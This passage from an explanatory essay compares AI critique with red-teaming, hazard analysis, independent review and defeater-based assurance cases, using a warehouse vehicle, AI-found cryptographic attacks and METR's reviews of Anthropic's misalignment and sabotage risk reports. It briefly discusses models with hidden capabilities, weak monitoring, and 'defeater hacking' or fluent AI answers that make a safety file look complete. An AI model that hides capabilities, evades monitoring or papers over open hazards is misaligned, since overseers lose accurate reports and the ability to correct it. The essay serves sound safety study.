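Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ, applies to a model with a small chance ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps. For a trip of 200 steps, keeping the chance of any error below 1 in 10,000 requires an ε of about 1 in 2 million. Even then, the chance of an error over a day of 300 trips is about 3 per cent. The bound suits errors that can arise at any moment, such as a worker doing something the model excludes. It doesn't suit a missing variable, which is missing on every trip or on none. If a missing variable is the only doubt, a model with a 98.3 per cent chance of being right still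 has that chance after a million trips.

Test drives can also reduce this kind of doubt, and the calculation is similar to the one for critics. If the only possible flaws would raise the risk of a collision to 1 in 900 per trip, then 3,000 trips among dummies without a collision would cut the doubt from 1.7 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. But if the flaw is a missing variable for water, trips in dry conditions would not reduce the doubt.

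### Does passing a test count as support?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no number of passed tests makes a scientific theory more probable. Tests can only corroborate a theory, meaning that it has survived serious attempts to refute it. On this view, one attempt to make the vehicle skid might corroborate the warehouse model far more than ten thousand dry trips would.

Popper regarded corroboration as a report on past performance only, which makes it hard for the owner to use when deciding whether to run the vehicle tomorrow. His reason for rejecting probabilities is also weaker here, because he was thinking of universal laws, which cover infinitely many cases. A model of one warehouse is much narrower in scope, and the track record of the author's earlier models gives a basis for estimating π.

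Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, keeps Popper's emphasis on hard tests but defines them using probability. For her, a claim passes a severe test if it fits the results and the results would very probably have fit it less well if it were false. For the claim that a model has no serious flaw, the second condition requires the critic to have high recall. Mayo doesn't use a prior probability, so she and a Bayesian can disagree about an easy test. Suppose only 1 per cent of an author's models are flawed and the critic approves everything it reads. A Bayesian would be 99 per cent confident in the model because of the author's record. Mayo would object that the model hasn't been tested, because the critic would have approved it even if it were flawed.

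Mayo's approach also discourages a single verdict on the whole document. Suppose a critic finds 95 per cent of planted wrong numbers but only 10 per cent of planted omissions, and each type of flaw has a 20 per cent chance of being present before the review. After a clean report, the chance of a wrong number is 1.2 per cent, but the chance of an omission is still 18 per cent. The report is good evidence that the numbers are right but almost no evidence that nothing was omitted, and an owner told only "no flaws found" wouldn't know that.

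### Removing doubts one at a time

Safety engineers have a method that relies less on numbers. In eliminative argumentation, they list the reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and try to remove each one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types:

- **Rebutting:** a reason the claim may be false. The vehicle may not stop in time if the floor is wet.
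- **Undermining:** a reason the evidence may be unreliable. The gauge that measured friction may have been faulty.
- **Undercutting:** a gap between the evidence and the claim. The gauge may have worked, but someone used it in only one aisle.

Confidence grows as defeaters are resolved, but it isn't clear by how much. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to report the number of resolved defeaters beside the total, so that 8|10 means eight resolved out of ten. The notation doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A team could also turn 8|10 into 18|20 by inventing ten trivial doubts and dismissing them. A careful team that found two more real problems would go from 8|10 to 8|12 and look worse until it resolved them.

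A deeper objection is that nobody knows whether the list is complete. The team might score 10|10 without having thought of rain.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's reply is part of Assurance 2.0, their framework for writing assurance cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). They require a case to be "indefeasible": its authors must be confident that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change the decision. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) concedes that full knowledge would require omniscience, so the realistic goal is well-justified belief.

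The framework turns completeness into a claim that people can challenge. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a case that divides a claim into separate parts. A reviewer who suspects that the division leaves out some cases attaches a defeater. Until someone investigates it, the software marks that step as unsupported, and the top claim loses its support too. If the defeater is right, the engineers must change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. If the defeater is wrong, they can keep the refutation on file for the next person who has the same doubt.

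In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby supports the claim that a list of hazards is complete with evidence about how the engineers searched for them, including their method and how diligently they applied it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests monitoring the system in operation to address doubts about conditions outside the developer's control.

This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it only partly answers the objection. A diligent team can still overlook rain, and a group with a shared blind spot may agree sooner because nobody raises the awkward case. AI critics don't necessarily fix this. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested an older language model that had trouble with defeaters that challenged unstated assumptions. A critic's record of finding planted omissions would be better evidence of completeness than a description of its method, because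 it shows how often the method works.

### Trust in codes that nobody has broken

Cryptography has relied on failed attacks as evidence of security for decades. A typical security proof shows that anyone who broke a code could also solve some mathematical problem. Nobody has proved that the problems behind today's public-key encryption are hard, but cryptographers believe they are because many capable people have tried to solve them and failed. In 2026, AI systems joined these attempts, and the results showed how much confidence the earlier failures had justified.

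HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had been open to public scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened it. Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to develop and check the attack, The Hacker News (2026) reports. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key in HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of 67 million. Two larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme anyway. The four years of scrutiny were evidently poor at detecting this type of flaw.

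A more important result followed on 30 November, when Anthropic published Claude's work on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice-based codes depend on lattice problems that are easy to state but apparently very hard to solve. Some use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes the codes faster and their keys smaller. These include ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits this extra structure.

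The algorithm matters because of how the computation it needs grows with *n*, the size of each structured component. If the computation needed for an attack grows like 2ⁿ, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies it by 2²⁵⁶. If it grows like *n* to the power log₂ *n*, the same change multiplies it by only 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. The computation for the new algorithm grows in the second way when the number of components is fixed. But it rises steeply with that number, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by adding components while *n* stays at 256.

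The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts that Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, called the scale of the attack "galactic". Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than the best earlier attacks require. The panel expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make the standards any easier to break.

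Opinions differ on how much confidence the standards have lost. Before seeing the paper, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". After its release, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the overhead of extra components (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that the algorithm had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in two major standards. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. These positions are compatible, because a discovery can make a future break more likely without making one feasible today.

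The failed searches are just as relevant. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice code, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this, together with other results from Claude that strengthen the theoretical basis of the unstructured codes, as "meaningful evidence" that those codes are secure against quantum computers. Claude's success with structured lattices shows that it was capable of finding attacks, which makes its failure elsewhere more informative. But it succeeded by exploiting the structure, so that success doesn't show how good it is at finding weaknesses in unstructured lattices.

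To judge a failed search, outsiders need to know how hard the searcher tried. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they put into each. Without those records, the public hears mainly about the codes that were broken and can't estimate recall.

Older codes may have less of an advantage over newer ones than their age suggests. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December US officials said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the advice to move to newer codes, because people have studied them less. He then heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve system, had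 been broken. Cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet read the messages. Mathematicians have been attacking elliptic-curve codes since the 1980s, so if the report is correct, decades of failed human attacks were weaker evidence of security against an AI attacker than they seemed.

A model of one warehouse will never get that much scrutiny. Cryptographers also have a precise problem that anyone can attack from a desk, while a critic of the warehouse model may need to visit the loading bay. Even so, CIRG doesn't advise relying on a code's survival alone. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support, combinations of codes with different mathematical foundations, and systems in which engineers can replace a code quickly. In the warehouse, the equivalent of quick replacement would be the ability to slow every vehicle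 on the day a critic finds the wet floor, without waiting for a new proof.

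## How does AI critique compare with red-teaming and independent review in safety engineering?

People had organised ways of attacking each other's plans and designs long before AI critics existed. AI critique of a world model has more in common with the methods engineers use to look for wrong assumptions on paper than with red-teaming, though it is often called red-teaming.

### Red-teaming, from war games to AI

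The term "red team" comes from war games. In the 1820s, Prussian officers moved red and blue pieces across a map while an umpire decided who won each fight. During the Cold War, American planners used "red" for the side that played the Soviet Union. The term later came to mean any group whose job is to think like an opponent, including one that only criticises a plan.

A red team can win and still have its findings ignored. In 2002 the US military ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy force. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, then sank 16 American ships in the simulation with cruise missiles and small boats. Thousands of troops still had other parts of the plan to practise, so the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his side could do from then on.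 Van Riper gave up his command in protest, saying the exercise had become scripted.

From about 1970, "tiger teams" broke into the US military's own computers to test their security. Companies now pay for similar attacks, and through bug bounties they also pay outsiders who report flaws. AI developers test language models in the same way, using people or other models to write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers.

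### Hazard analysis

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team of designers and operators works through a plant's drawings one section at a time. They combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, they ask what could cause it, what would happen next and what would prevent harm. The study ends when the team has tried every guide word on every section.

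In the warehouse, reviewers who consider "less grip" will readily think of the wet floor. But someone has to list grip as a quantity first, which is one reason to include people who work in the building.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method. As Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, explain, it assumes that most accidents in complex systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the system and ask how each control action could be unsafe. For the vehicle's brakes, the four possibilities are:

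- The vehicle doesn't brake when a worker steps out.
- It brakes hard with a loose pallet on board, and the pallet slides off.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes before it has stopped.

The second is the falling pallet that the warehouse specification missed. Asking the same questions about the command to drive on would reveal the case of a worker trapped under the vehicle. The analysts find the wet floor a step later, when they ask why a vehicle that brakes on time might still fail to stop.

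*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) urges AI developers to publish the hazard analysis method they use. Developers without one could start by having one or two people try STPA, which someone already working in system safety could learn in a few weeks.

### Independent verification and validation

In independent verification and validation, a separate organisation reviews a developer's work. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification describes what people need. A safety proof covers only verification. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes three kinds of independence. Reviewers should form their own understanding of the problem, choose for themselves what to examine, and have a budget that the developer doesn't control.

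A review should check whether the assumptions behind a safety proof match the conditions the system will face, as the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996 because a number related to its horizontal speed grew too large for the navigation software to store. The software came from Ariane 4, on which the number could never get that large, so engineers had left that calculation unprotected. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. A proof that the software was safe on Ariane 4's flight path could have been valid, but it would not have covered Ariane 5's.

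The inquiry found that the navigation unit's specification didn't include Ariane 5's flight path, and that nobody had tested the unit with that path. The investigators recommended that outsiders join reviews of specifications and code, and that reviewers consider the substance of the arguments instead of just confirming that checks had taken place.

### Attacking the argument

A safety case collects the reasons for believing that a system is safe, and a search for defeaters looks for grounds to doubt those reasons. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this search with two older methods. Fault tree analysis traces the events that could lead to a hazard, and failure modes analysis works out what happens when a component fails. Even if either analysis is correct, the conclusion drawn from it in the safety case could be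 wrong.

Gohar and colleagues sorted published defeaters into seven categories, one of which is logical fallacies. An example is "arguing from ignorance", such as concluding that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. An owner who trusts a world model only because critics found nothing makes the same mistake.

| Practice | What it attacks | Who attacks | What ends the search | Who must answer |
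|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | A plan or running system | People acting as the enemy | Time or money runs out | Often nobody in particular |
| HAZOP | A design | Designers and operators, with a trained leader | The team has tried every guide word on every section | A named person for each action |
| STPA | A design, including the people who control it | Safety analysts | They have checked every control action in four ways | The designers |
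| Independent verification and validation | Specifications, code and tests | A separate organisation | It has completed the agreed checks | The developer |
| Search for defeaters | A safety case | Its authors, reviewers or regulators | They judge that no serious doubt remains | The authors of the case |
| AI critique | A world model or specification | One or more AI systems | The budget runs out or objections stop | Whoever the owner appoints, if anyone |

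AI critique examines the same sort of document as hazard analysis, but it usually stops for the same reasons as red-teaming. The owner could change that by giving the critic a grid to complete. A grid of 40 quantities and seven guide words would contain 280 questions. A human team spending ten minutes on each would need about 47 hours of meetings, while an AI system could produce a first draft far sooner.

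The grid would be little use if the 40 quantities came from the world model, which doesn't include water. A HAZOP team works from drawings of the plant, so the critic should likewise have the building's floor plan and a list of everything that passes through the doors. "Other than dry concrete" is then an obvious entry for the loading bay.

### Language models as safety analysts

In the CoDefeater test, Gohar, Lutz and their colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to find defeaters in two safety cases. The first, for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, had 61 claims and 103 defeaters that people had already found. The second, for a small drone's battery, had six claims and 20 defeaters. The model was given one claim at a time and no description of either system.

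It fully matched more than half of the experts' 123 defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14 per cent. Its recall was therefore about 86 per cent if partial matches count, but could be little more than 50 per cent if they don't.

One miss illustrates the model's trouble with unstated assumptions. CERN's protection system monitors a 10 MHz signal to detect its loss. In one defeater, the experts questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one could give a false indication. GPT-3.5's analysis assumed that it was. That is a bad sign for a critic of world models, although GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

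When Gohar and Lutz's team asked GPT-3.5 for more defeaters in the drone case, it gave five plausible ones that the people had missed. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging birds, which do attack drones. The model also produced repetitive and far-fetched defeaters, such as budget constraints. The team didn't measure what share of its defeaters were valid.

More recent work focuses more on the analyst's own failures. Tetteh and colleagues point out that a language model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". To rely less on the model's memory, their STPA tool uses ordinary code to create four slots for every control action, and the model has to fill each with an unsafe case or explain why there isn't one. This makes it hard for the model to skip a question about the brakes, but it doesn't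 help if the model leaves a controller out of the diagram, because the code then creates no slots for that controller's actions.

Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse itself. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of the 21 rules the tool follows in its analyses and all eight rules for managing the tool, while a weaker pair recovered 12 and three. A program scored the output by looking for expected phrases. The results suggest that stronger models do better, but they don't measure how many of the hazards experts identify the tool would also find. None of the paper's main findings compares the hazards the tool identified with a list that human analysts drew up independently.

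One of the team's smaller findings is that a tool can undercount the overlap between critics, which can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. An early version of their tool reported that two models disagreed completely, when they had only given the same controllers different names. After the team switched to comparing words, the tool's match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning. An owner who relied on such a count would greatly overestimate the number of undiscovered flaws.

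In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) focus on what happens after someone raises an objection, or "defeater". They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater, including who or what found it, which assumption it challenges, how serious it is and what risk remains after the response. They tried the resulting template on a drone and a molecular circuit, but didn't test AI critics.

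In the drone example, one assumption in the safety case was that combining several sensors made detection more reliable. According to the card, when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors, and the drone alternated between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card also lists the proposed remedy, which is to keep the camera from pointing too near the sun, so a reviewer can ask how that would help with bad calibration.

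### How review fails

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for photographs of the wing in orbit. Investigators found that the shuttle programme funded its own safety staff. They recommended a technical authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly, with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

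The warehouse needs a similar separation. A manager who has to open the site by Monday shouldn't write the critic's instructions, set its budget or decide which objections count. A critic that uses another company's model still isn't independent if the manager can delete its report.

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had recently completed, should have revealed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of service, so the work had become a paperwork exercise. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without properly reading the reports.

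The Nimrod had a safety case, a list of hazards and an outside reviewer, but unresolved hazards didn't stop the approval. A duty to respond to objections needs consequences, so each serious objection should have a named person to answer it, and the vehicle shouldn't enter service until that person has. Tetteh and colleagues built a small version of this into their tool. It won't produce a PDF or email a report while errors remain unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it.

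AI could make the paperwork problem worse. An AI author could write a fluent answer to every open hazard in an afternoon, and the file would look complete even if nobody had inspected the pipes. *Defeater Cards* also warns of "defeater hacking", where a team lists trivial doubts and omits serious ones to make its case look strong. The owner can guard against both by having someone outside the project pick some closed objections and check the evidence in the warehouse.

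### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers now publish safety arguments, and outsiders have begun to review them. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models up to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". The report's argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company's list of threats is sufficient. The claim about threats is the same sort of claim as saying that a list of hazards is complete.

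Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

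This example shows why a critic should examine the argument as well as the conclusion. A reviewer who reported only agreement would have left out the main finding. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable, whereas working safeguards would give reassurance that lasts longer.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It prompted only minor changes, which did not affect the conclusions.

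METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI systems would automate AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

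A developer's reply to a review can improve the argument. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the company revised the report in March, and METR reviewed the revision. The August report also includes a review, written by Claude, of the risk assessment. This may be a useful check, but it has none of the independence specified in IEEE 1012, because Claude is both the company's product and one of the systems under assessment.

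### Can critique support a numerical guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues object that red-teaming, like other testing, gives no rigorous, quantifiable guarantee, partly because a later attacker may be more skilled than the red team. They rate verifiers on a scale from Level 0 to Level 10, with automated red-teaming at Level 4. A strong guarantee needs at least Level 8, where the tester can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour the search hasn't covered.

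The objection is right about red-teaming, but it also applies to the framework's foundations. The scale measures how thoroughly a verifier checks a system against a world model, not whether the model is right. Critics and auditors have to judge that, and they can miss errors just as red-teamers can.

Fault trees, which Dalrymple and colleagues mention as a way to get stronger numbers, have the same weakness. Suppose the vehicle's camera and bumper each fail 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in a million. If a power surge also disables both 1 time in 10,000, they fail together about 1 time in 9,900, roughly a hundred times as often. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but an analyst will use the second figure only if someone has thought of the surge.

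The framework still has an advantage over attacking the finished vehicle, because a critic that corrects the model's friction value changes the proof for every trip the model covers. A red team that causes one crash has found one bad trip, and the engineers have to work out what else the crash implies.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a partial defence against the assumptions that critics miss. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check during operation whether the world model's assumptions hold. If they don't, control passes to a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The warehouse vehicle could compare its actual stopping distance with the predicted one each time it brakes, and slow to a crawl when the two differ. It would then respond to water, worn tyres or spilled oil even if nobody had listed them, but only after a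 first slippery stop, which could injure a worker in its path.
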